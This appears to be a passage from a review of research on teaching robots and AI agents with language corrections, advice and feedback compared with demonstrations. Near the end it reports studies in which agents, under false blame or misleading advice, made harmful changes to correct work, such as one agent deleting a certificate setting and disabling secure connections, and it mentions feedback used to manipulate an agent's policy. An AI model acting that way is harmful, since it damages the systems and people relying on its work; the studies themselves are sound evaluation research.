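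Advice has a clearer advantage when the teacher can't demonstrate at all. In another test, people couldn't directly control the agent, a simulated four-legged robot, but they could click on the place it should go next. Half an hour of clicking taught the robot about as well as a scripted reward that used 3,000 more units.

Most of this advice came during the attempt and concerned the next move, so it was closer to a running instruction than a correction. The researchers also tried adding advice after the attempt, which lets a coach work at any time. Advice added afterward did at least as well as live advice in the mazes but worse in BabyAI.

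### Describing what the agent did

A teacher may also be unable to demonstrate because the task needs specialist knowledge. In *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021), the teacher only has to describe what the agent did. If the agent should walk down a hall to a bathroom but ends up beside a pool table, the teacher describes the route to the pool table. The agent then stores its attempt as a correct response to that description, which is called hindsight relabeling. The description isn't a correction, because it doesn't mention the mistake or how to fix it, but the agent gradually learns which words go with which movements.

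Under this protocol, called ILIAD, an untrained agent wanders aimlessly, and descriptions of that wandering teach it little about useful requests. The training algorithm therefore begins by mixing the agent's attempts with plausible ones from a second policy, which can learn from recordings without descriptions. The agent learned almost nothing without this mixing, so the method depended on examples of sensible behavior even though it needed no demonstrations of the requested tasks.

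The study compared three kinds of teacher on two tasks: navigating through photographs of real buildings, and editing words by writing regular expressions, a compact code for finding and replacing text. Simulated teachers, built from data that people had written, gave all the feedback.

| Feedback | Navigation: success | Navigation: responses needed | Word editing: success | Word editing: responses needed |
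|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32.0% | 45,000 | 93.0% | 118,000 |
| Descriptions | 31.9% | 406,000 | 89.0% | 573,000 |
| Yes/no reward for the whole attempt | 20.5% | Never reached | 0.0% | Never reached |

"Responses needed" is the number of responses it took to reach 30% success in navigation or 85% in word editing on a separate set of examples. Descriptions needed nine times as many responses as demonstrations for navigation and about five times as many for word editing. They would therefore save time only if each took less than a ninth as long to produce in navigation, or less than about a fifth as long in word editing. Nguyen and colleagues don't say which takes less effort, because that depends on the teacher. A programmer may find it easy to write a regular expression, while someone else may only be able to say that every "n" turned into a "c".

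All these numbers are far too large for one human teacher. The agents began with random weights, and a policy that already understood language would probably need much less data.

### Yes/no feedback from people playing a game

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) used feedback from real people. In its game, a person and an agent collect sets of cards in a 3D world. The person types instructions and can press a positive or negative button at any time while the agent carries them out. A program assigns each press to the action the person was probably watching, allowing 0.2 seconds for reaction time. An action with no feedback can take its reward from one of the next eight actions.

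Over 11 rounds of play and retraining, the agent's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, partly because people learned to give instructions that suited it. When the same pool of players used the first and last agents without being told which was which, the agents scored 70.4% and 83.6%, so about a seventh of the original gain came from the players. The 46,573 instructions cost about $16,000, or 34 cents each.

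In a second experiment, one agent trained on button-press feedback from 200 games per round, while another trained on demonstrations from the same number of games between two people. The agents had similar accuracy, but the comparison lasted only three rounds because the demonstrations ran out. The feedback took less labor to collect because each game needed one person instead of two.

This seems to conflict with Co-Reyes and colleagues' rooms task, in which yes/no remarks were almost useless. The results probably differ because of how often the feedback came and what it had to convey. Co-Reyes and colleagues' agent got one remark per attempt and had to work out which of several rooms was right. Suhr and Artzi's agent got feedback on most of its actions and chose from only five. It had also already learned from 8,790 demonstrated instructions, so the button presses only had to adjust a policy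 that was usually right. When the researchers discarded the negative presses, the agent learned more slowly, reaching 76.8% in the fourth round instead of 81.0%.

### CoachSI: telling a stalled robot the next step

CoachSI, which Tao and colleagues published in November 2026, is the cleanest recent comparison because only the source of the training data varied, not the amount. It starts from a common failure of robot policies, which is stalling partway through long tasks. The two policies in the study succeeded 79.2% and 86.2% of the time on single skills in a simulated kitchen, such as opening a cabinet. When a task combined several skills, they often finished one step and then stopped making progress. In 97% of cases, a robot that had stalled for 320 time steps made no progress in the next 320.

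To test whether words could help, the researchers restored the simulator to 500 stalled states and let the same policy continue with a different instruction. Naming the right next step made the policy 4.6 times as likely to complete it, an increase of 10.5 percentage points. These figures imply a rise from about 3% to 13%, so most stalled robots still didn't complete the step in the time allowed.

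Two controls on 228 of these states show that the content of the instruction mattered:

- **A paraphrase of the original task** raised completion of the next step by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. The right next step did 9.4 points better than the paraphrase.
- **The wrong step** made the robot less likely to finish the task than if nobody had changed the instruction.

The researchers then used coaching to produce training data:

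1. Before each short sequence of movements, a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, sees the task, a list of its steps and three camera views. It chooses the first unfinished step, or keeps the original instruction if every step is done.
2. The robot's policy carries out the chosen instruction. The coach never controls the movements.
3. The system keeps only the attempts that succeed and relabels them with the original task, as if the robot had heard nothing else.
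4. The policy trains on these attempts and then works without the coach.

Suppose the task is to put a croissant in a pan and turn on the stove. If the robot puts the croissant in the pan and then stalls, the coach tells it to turn on the burner. The stored attempt shows the robot doing both steps in response to the full task.

The researchers retrained one of the two policies, a model that predicts future video frames and converts the prediction into movements. Every version trained on 48,000 samples, of which 80% were the same human demonstrations and 20% came from the source listed in the table. The researchers tested each version 1,080 times across 18 long tasks in kitchens it hadn't seen.

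| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Before retraining | 47.4% |
| Before retraining, with the image-only coach present | 41.9% |
| Retrained on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Retrained on its own successes | 51.9% |
| Retrained on coached successes, coach sees only images | 56.8% |
| Retrained on coached successes, coach reads the simulator's state as text | 59.3% |

The best version beat human demonstrations by 9.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 16.3). The image-only version, which is closer to what a real robot could use, beat them by 7.3 points (1.7 to 13.9). Its lead over the policy's own successes was less certain, at 4.8 points (0.6 to 9.5).

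Coaching produced fewer successes than the policy working alone, 694 compared with 794. But a third of the coached successes began in situations where the policy had failed without help, so they contained behavior it couldn't have learned from its own successes. The policy also tended to improve more on tasks where coaching turned more failures into successes. Relabeling the coached attempts was also essential. When they kept the coach's step-by-step instructions, success reached only 51.7%, because the policy hadn't learned to connect the later steps with the original task.

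### Why the coach hurt when it stayed

With the image-only coach present, the policy completed 28.7% of the test attempts it had failed alone, yet its overall success rate fell by 5.5 percentage points. Kwon and colleagues' formula for recovered failures and broken successes can be used to estimate the harm. The policy alone failed 52.6% of attempts, so the recovered failures added about 15 points (0.526 × 0.287). For the overall rate to fall by 5.5 points, new failures must have subtracted about 21 points, which is more than four in ten of the attempts the policy had completed alone. Some of these changes are due to chance, since the same policy doesn't succeed on exactly the same attempts twice.

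A coach this disruptive can still produce good training data because the system discards every failed attempt. Its bad advice wastes simulator time but reaches the training set only if the robot succeeds despite it.

### What the comparison leaves open

CoachSI ran only in simulation, where a program can tell exactly whether an attempt succeeded. A real robot would need another way to check for success, and mistakes in that check would let failed attempts into the training data. The coach also chose from a prewritten list of steps for each task, phrased like instructions the policy could already follow, so it didn't have to break down an unfamiliar task or find wording the robot could act on.

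The training method also put demonstrations at a disadvantage. It updated only part of the network that predicts video and froze the part that produces movements, so the policy couldn't learn new movements. The extra demonstrations also apparently came from the same collection as the policy's original training data and may have contained little that was new to it. The result shows that this policy learned what to do next better from coached successes than from demonstrations, but not that coached successes are better training data in general.

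No person wrote any of the corrections, so the study can't compare a human corrector with a human demonstrator. Its "equal budget" is an equal number of training samples, and the coached samples required no human time except to write the lists of steps.

### When a model can replace a human corrector

CoachSI's coach, working from camera images, provided most of the benefit of perfect advice, while GPT-5 mini's corrections in CORRECTVLA fixed no failures. The two results are compatible because the models were given different tasks.

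CoachSI's coach had a much easier judgement to make than GPT-5 mini. The coach had to recognise which step was unfinished, for example that the stove was still off. The policy then worked out the movements, and the coach could revise its answer a moment later. GPT-5 mini had to judge the size and timing of a miss, for example that the gripper should have gone two centimetres lower at 1.5 seconds, and it could not adjust its answer during the attempt.

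A stronger model may not remove this difference. Kwon and colleagues point to tests in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly. It handled new tasks that depended on meaning, but it misjudged lift heights, approach angles and the timing of corrections even when it seemed to understand what to do. Similarly, people in the ARCHITECT experiments noticed a height error that the model's corrections didn't fix.

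No study has given the same model both jobs on the same robot, so differences between the models, prompts and policies could also explain part of the gap. On present evidence, a model is a reasonable substitute for a person when:

- the robot is doing the wrong step or no step, and the camera shows it
- someone can list the possible steps in advance
- the policy can already carry out each step
- a reliable check removes failed attempts before training

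A person is still a safer choice than a model for writing corrections to errors of distance, force or timing. If a model writes them, it would make sense to show it the result and let it adjust, or to give it measurements as well as images.

### When demonstrations still win

Naming the next step can't help a robot that hasn't learned to perform that step. Shi and colleagues also found this limit with their two-armed robot.

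Demonstrations can help a lot in such cases. In *Hand2Robot* (2026), a robot learned to place a vase, open a box and insert toast. Its average success rate rose from 48.3% with 20 demonstrations per task to 60.0% with 40 and 81.7% with 60. Extra demonstrations added only 2 points in CoachSI, where the policy already had most of the skills and the training method couldn't add new ones.

Demonstrations are also starting to take less work to collect. *Hand2Robot* converts videos of human hands into training data for robots. Adding 100 converted videos to 20 robot demonstrations raised the success rate to 80.0%, nearly as much as adding 40 more robot demonstrations, although training on the videos alone achieved only 8.3%. In *TANDEM*, a planning program carries out the parts of a task it can manage, and a person operates the robot only for the rest. A study that compares corrections with demonstrations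 recorded entirely by hand may therefore overstate how much time corrections save.

More demonstrations don't always help. Bahety and colleagues note that retraining on human takeovers can require tens to hundreds of interactions and still fail when the scene changes.

### When showing is more robust than telling

Words work only if the learner can connect them to what it perceives. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths tested this with human learners in *Show or Tell?* (2020), using a version of the shape-collecting game. Teachers either sent chat messages or played the same round while the learner watched. Some teachers could see both the objects' values and the shapes and colours that the learner saw, while others saw only the values.

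| What the teacher could see | Learner's score after chat | Learner's score after demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Values, shapes and colours | 100 | 98 |
| Values only | 59 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the shapes didn't raise scores on average. These teachers couldn't write "pink circles are good", so they commented on particular objects instead, as in "the first one was good", which didn't apply to the next round. Demonstrators collected the most valuable objects, which worked whatever they could see.

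Words were more precise than demonstrations, though. Learners who watched demonstrations learned the general rule that circles were good, but only those taught by chat with a shared view correctly weighted pink circles, the most valuable kind.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, found that this advantage of language grew with the complexity of the rule. Both language and demonstrations could teach that blue objects were good, but language worked better for a rule such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". Learners who watched demonstrations of such rules tended to infer something simpler. Demonstrators found these rules easy to show, but their learners found them hard to learn because they had to work out the reason for each movement. When the researchers again hid the shapes and colours from teachers, language lost its advantage.

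*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern in simulated agents that had to invent their own way of communicating. Language worked better than demonstrations for harder tasks and with weak teachers. Agents that relied on demonstrations failed to learn when data were limited.

For a robot, the equivalent of a hidden colour is anything a person can see but the policy can't distinguish. "Hold it by the handle" is useless to a policy that doesn't represent handles, while a recorded grasp still shows where the gripper went. The human studies don't settle how to teach movement, because the learners already knew how to collect shapes and only had to learn which ones to choose. The 2023 study notes that teachers of dance, sport and medical procedures rely heavily on demonstration, even though these fields have large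 specialist vocabularies. In CORGI's drawing test, the visual overlay also led to higher scores than corrections did, but to less improvement.

The 2020 study suggests teaching the general behavior with demonstrations and then using corrections for the details. Suhr and Artzi's agent and CoachSI's policy both learned in this order, so their results show what feedback can add to demonstrations rather than whether it can replace them. When Suhr and Artzi started with about a quarter as many demonstrations, five rounds of feedback raised the agent's accuracy from 34.8% to 64.2%, still below the 70.6% that the agents with all the demonstrations had reached before any feedback.

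## Ambiguous, wrong and ignored corrections

A correction can still fail after the teacher has given it. The agent may connect it to the wrong object, react to it without using its content, or follow it faithfully when the teacher was mistaken. These failures look different in the agent's behavior:

| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous correction | Changes something, but not what the teacher meant |
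| Ignored correction | Moves the same way whatever the sentence says, or repeats its mistake |
| Unlucky wording | Succeeds with one phrasing and fails with a synonym |
| Harmful steering | Fails at a task that it completes without the correction |
| Wrong correction | Follows the advice and spoils work that was right |

### Working out which rule the teacher meant

Appelgren and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections*, built an agent that has to resolve an ambiguous correction while it learns what the words mean. The agent stacks ten coloured blocks into a single tower, which must obey rules that only the teacher knows. When an action makes a correct tower impossible, the teacher objects, for example with "No, put red blocks on blue blocks." This could mean either of two rules:

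- Every red block must sit on a blue block, but a blue block can have anything on top.
- Every blue block must have a red block on top, but a red block can sit on anything.

A speaker would stress "red" for the first rule and "blue" for the second, but typed text doesn't show the stress. The words "red" and "blue" are also new to the agent, which receives each block's colour as three numbers and has no categories for grouping colours.

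The teacher points at the tower if its top two blocks break the rule, or at a block on the table if that block can no longer go anywhere. Because a correction has to contradict what the agent did, pointing at the tower leaves only two explanations. Either the teacher meant the first rule and the tower has a red block on one that isn't blue, or they meant the second rule and the tower has a block that isn't red on a blue one.

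The agent weighs these explanations using its current estimates of the colours. Suppose it gives the top block a 90% chance of being red and the block below a 20% chance of being blue. The first explanation gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second gets 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the first has a probability of 0.72/0.74, or about 97%. The chance that the top block is red also rises to 97%, and the agent stores its colour as an example of "red" with that weight. If both estimates were 50%, the explanations would be equally likely and the agent would need more corrections to tell them apart.

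A simulated teacher corrected the agent on four problems, each with 50 sets of blocks. The agent made fewer mistakes on all four than one that used only the word "no" and the pointing, and on most it eventually made almost none. Words helped much more when three rules all mentioned red than when three rules named six different colours, because the agent could reuse what it had learned about red.

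The method assumes that the teacher is always right and follows a strategy the agent knows. After a correction, the agent is certain that at least one of the two rules applies. A single mistaken correction would therefore give it a false rule. Later corrections could switch it to the other rule but never make it reject both.

### "No, I meant the other one"

*Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections* (Röder and Eppe, 2022) has an agent learn by trial and error what such corrections mean. A simulated robot arm gets an instruction such as "reach the cuboid" when two cuboids are on the table. If it touches the red one but the instructor meant the blue one, a script appends "sorry, the blue cuboid" to the instruction.

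The policy takes both the instruction and the correction as input because a correction often leaves out what the instruction already contained. For example, the agent can't tell whether "actually, the green" refers to a green cube or a green cuboid unless it still has the instruction to grasp a cube. The same kind of correction also works when the robot doesn't know a word, such as "azure", or when the instructor named the wrong object by accident.

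In Röder and Eppe's experiments, half of the training attempts included a correction. The agent learned to act on corrections when reaching for objects and pushing them, though corrections such as "not the red one" were slightly harder to learn than ones that named the right object. With only two objects, the agent hardly needs to understand the words, because any correction means "the other one". Three objects make a better test, and with three the agent needed millions of steps of pushing practice to do better than it could have by solving only the attempts without corrections. Röder and Eppe left out tasks that were too hard for their agent.

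A robot may also understand a correction but be unable to follow it from its current position. In experiments in *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a user changed the request after a simulated robot had started, for example by saying "the milk, not the butter". When the new request was a different task, one policy completed it in 7% of attempts and another in 20%. The half-finished first task had left the robot in positions that the policies' training data didn't cover.

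Zhang and colleagues' remedy, "undo before redo", has the robot open its gripper, repeat its past movements backwards and then start on the new instruction. This raised success to 91% and 100% without any training. But it only works for movements the robot can reverse, so it could undo a reach for the butter but not a spill.

### Corrections that change behavior without being understood

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a robot policy used the content of a correction. They added an unknown offset to every movement, which pushed the arm off course, and a language model watched the robot and suggested adjustments such as "push right, slightly". Adding this feedback to the instruction of a policy that had never trained on feedback lowered its success rate from 42% to 16% with random offsets, and from 96% to 84% with no offset. The opposite feedback changed the policy's planned movement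 in the same way, so the policy was reacting to the extra text and not to its meaning.

Training the policy on the same situation with different feedback helped keep it from ignoring the feedback. If the feedback changes from "push right" to "push left", the target movement changes too, so the policy can't predict it without using the feedback. Adding these examples raised success from 47% to 82% with a constant offset and from 56% to 80% with random offsets.

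Feedback can also make language models more likely to repeat a mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied six small models that call software tools. All six became more likely to write a failed call again once that call and its error message were in the transcript. They repeated it exactly on 19% of test items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the failed call. The error message made it slightly worse, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again. SDPO's self-teacher similarly tended to stick to the original attempt when that attempt was in its context. Describing the mistake without quoting it may therefore help, at least for small models.

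*Feedback Friction* (2025) found that language models resist outside feedback and ruled out several possible causes, including the models' confidence and their familiarity with the data. Changing how the models sampled their answers brought only modest improvements.

### When one word decides the outcome

A sentence can fail even if its meaning is clear. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) measured how small changes in an instruction affect two VLA policies, π0 and π0.5, in simulation. The study covered instructions, but corrections that enter a policy through the same input will probably have the same problem.

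| Policy | Better wording | Success | Worse wording | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" | 100% | "switch on the hot plate" | 2% |
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" | 100% | "turn on the stove" | 6% |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" | 69% | The same without "purple" | 8% |

Some effects were consistent. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered success by 19 percentage points for π0 and 56 for π0.5. Others were harder to predict. Calling the eggplant "purple" raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another, and changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised it by 44. π0 had these problems even though its training had included rephrased instructions.

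Watts and Cui then searched for the best wording of each task, which reduced π0's disadvantage on tasks with unfamiliar nouns from 21 points to 3. Much of what looks like an inability to do new tasks may therefore be trouble with the wording.

A policy that succeeds equally often however an instruction is worded may be ignoring the instruction. Convoluted wording lowered π0.5's success rate from 97% to 47% on tasks it had been fine-tuned on, but made no clear difference on other tasks, where the policy succeeded about half the time. There, only 5% of the pairs of phrasings differed significantly in success rate, about what chance would produce. Watts and Cui suggest that π0.5 responds to language only where it has been trained to.

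One remedy is a list of 10 to 20 rules for wording instructions, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". A language model derives the rules from scores given to many phrasings. Another model then uses them to rewrite each instruction once before the robot moves, without changing the robot's policy.

They tested the rules with π0 on 12 tasks not used to create them. With human-written instructions, the rules raised success from 23% to about 28%, and rewriting without the rules would have achieved a little under half of that gain. For π0.5, the rules raised success from 93.6% to 97.8% on fine-tuned tasks and made no difference on others. The rewriting takes roughly 4 to 20 seconds, which is acceptable before a task begins but too slow for urgent corrections.

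### Steering only when it is likely to help

Some corrections make a robot perform worse than it would have without them. This happened in the CoachSI study when a correction named the wrong step, and when Kwon and colleagues replayed a correction, it caused failures in attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) trains a model to find sentences that help a frozen robot policy and to withhold them when they might do harm.

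Their measure of success is language improvement:

Δ = success rate with the new sentences − success rate with the original instruction

If a robot succeeds 40% of the time with "put the bowls away" and 65% of the time with a series of more specific sentences, Δ is 0.25. A negative Δ means the new sentences did harm. The system learns in four steps:

1. A vision-language model describes what the robot is doing at each moment in videos, and a smaller model learns to produce similar sentences from camera images.
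2. Another language model rewrites each series of sentences in 16 ways. The robot tries them, and the smaller model trains on the series with the highest Δ.
3. An extra network learns to predict Δ from the first camera image and the instruction.
4. Calibration determines how high this prediction must be before the system steers the robot.

The last step is necessary because the predictions can be too optimistic in unfamiliar settings. The researchers measure Δ in new situations, pick out those where steering did harm, and set the threshold high enough to exclude about 90% of them.

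With 20 harmful cases, for example, the threshold is the 19th-lowest of their predicted scores. A new harmful case's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 21 positions among the old ones, and only two of those are above the threshold. The chance of steering in a new harmful case is therefore 2/21, or about 9.5%. This guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the ones used for calibration.

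| How often the system steered | Simulation: before calibration | Simulation: after | Real robot: before calibration | Real robot: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When steering would do harm | 38.9% | 9.3% | 61.1% | 2.2% |
| When steering would help | 70.2% | 67.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

In simulation, the overall success rate was 70.9% with constant steering, 75.0% when the system could refuse and 76.0% after calibration. Most of the gain came from the ability to refuse. The calibrated system also missed about a third of its chances to help.

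The learned sentences could correct an attempt that was going wrong. In one test, a person took a green cube back out of its basket. Without steering, the robot put it in the wrong basket, but with a new sentence from the model it chose the right one. Training the language model on 10 successful attempts per task worked at least as well as retraining the robot policy on 50.

The system uses the first image to decide whether to steer, so it can't change that decision halfway through an attempt. A model wrote all the sentences in this study. The same calibration could in principle be used to decide when to apply a person's correction, but Jeong and colleagues didn't test this.

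### Following a mistaken teacher

An agent needs to reject wrong corrections while still learning from its teacher's correct ones. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models handle bad advice. It added a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as changing the wrong file, to tasks from six benchmarks. The models could still solve every task by ignoring the suggestion.

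Misleading advice lowered scores in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on command-line tasks fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 was generally the most resistant, losing between 6% and 16% of its score. A system instruction warning the models about misleading suggestions helped only partly. All five models now have successors, which may do better. The advice came with the task, so the study doesn't show how the models would respond to a wrong comment on finished work.

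In the 365 tasks of *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), an agent starts with or produces correct work, and a message then falsely blames that work for a problem. The agent can find evidence that supports the work but can't check the accusation itself, so it should leave the work unchanged and ask for more information. The worst of the 14 models tested damaged correct work in 60% of runs.

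In one case, a manager blamed a website's certificate setting for a fault. The agent found no replacement certificate and recognised that deleting the setting would disable secure connections, but deleted it anyway. Weaker models tended to accept that the work was at fault and then make a harmful change, while stronger ones often did damage even after finding evidence that supported the work.

A short rule about evidence made the agents less likely to accept false blame. A check in the software around the agent, based on warning signs during the run, reduced the damage by 74%. The accusations were closer to blame than to corrections because they didn't specify what to change. The agents chose the harmful changes themselves.

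Giving up a correct answer under pressure and taking a harmful action seem to be separate problems. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) put similar kinds of pressure on seven models as they answered questions and as they acted as agents with a policy to follow. Five of the models never broke the policy's rule on verification, including some that readily gave up correct answers. An explicit rule may be easier to stick to under pressure than a judgement about evidence.

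People may also give false feedback deliberately, which Tayal and colleagues describe as a way to manipulate an agent's policy.

### Training with unreliable critics

A wrong correction can do more lasting harm if it becomes training data, as in Li and colleagues' tests with a weak critic. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) found that critics sometimes persisted in their own mistakes even when given the correct answer. The critiques improved noticeably when the critic had to restate the correct answer, judge the agent's response and then explain the judgement.

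The rewards used to train a critic can also be unreliable. Developers often reward only the critic's verdict on whether an answer is correct, and, as in the older benchmarks, a guess is right half the time. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) found that reducing the resulting noise in the rewards made a 7-billion-parameter model better at both solving mathematics problems and critiquing answers.

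Rewarding the critic for the agent's results avoids lucky verdicts but can make the critic too cautious. In early experiments for *Critique-RL* (2025), a small critic trained this way encouraged the agent to keep its answers, possibly because advice to change nothing can't make a correct answer wrong. The approach worked for Yu and colleagues, but it's worth tracking how often the critic recommends no change.

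### Checks to run

- Remove the correction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a large model resolved 89% of the problems in real conversations with the user's feedback and 70% without it. A small model resolved 53% and 26%. If removing the correction changes nothing, the agent either ignored it or didn't need it.
- Swap it with a correction of another attempt at the same task, much as Srivastava and colleagues swapped students to test CORGI.
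- Reverse it. Change "left" to "right" and compare the movements the robot plans before it carries them out. If the plan changes in the same way for both, the policy is reacting to the presence of text.
- Paraphrase it, and include the everyday names of objects. Use enough attempts to tell a real difference from chance (Watts and Cui used 50 to 72 per phrase). Try a nonsense sentence too, because a policy that does equally well with nonsense is ignoring the words.
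- Give it late. Wait until the robot is holding the wrong object, and compare the result with the same correction at the start. If only the late one fails, try returning the robot to an earlier position first.
- Give a wrong correction after a successful attempt. Record how often the agent damages its work and also how often it rejects valid corrections, since an agent that refuses everything would pass the first test.
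- Corrupt a known share of the training feedback. *UniSD* (2026) describes a test of this kind for self-distillation, in which the researchers changed the answers in 5 to 20% of the self-teacher's examples to wrong ones and retrained each method from the start. Comparing the results with training on clean data shows how accurate the feedback needs to be before it is worth collecting more.
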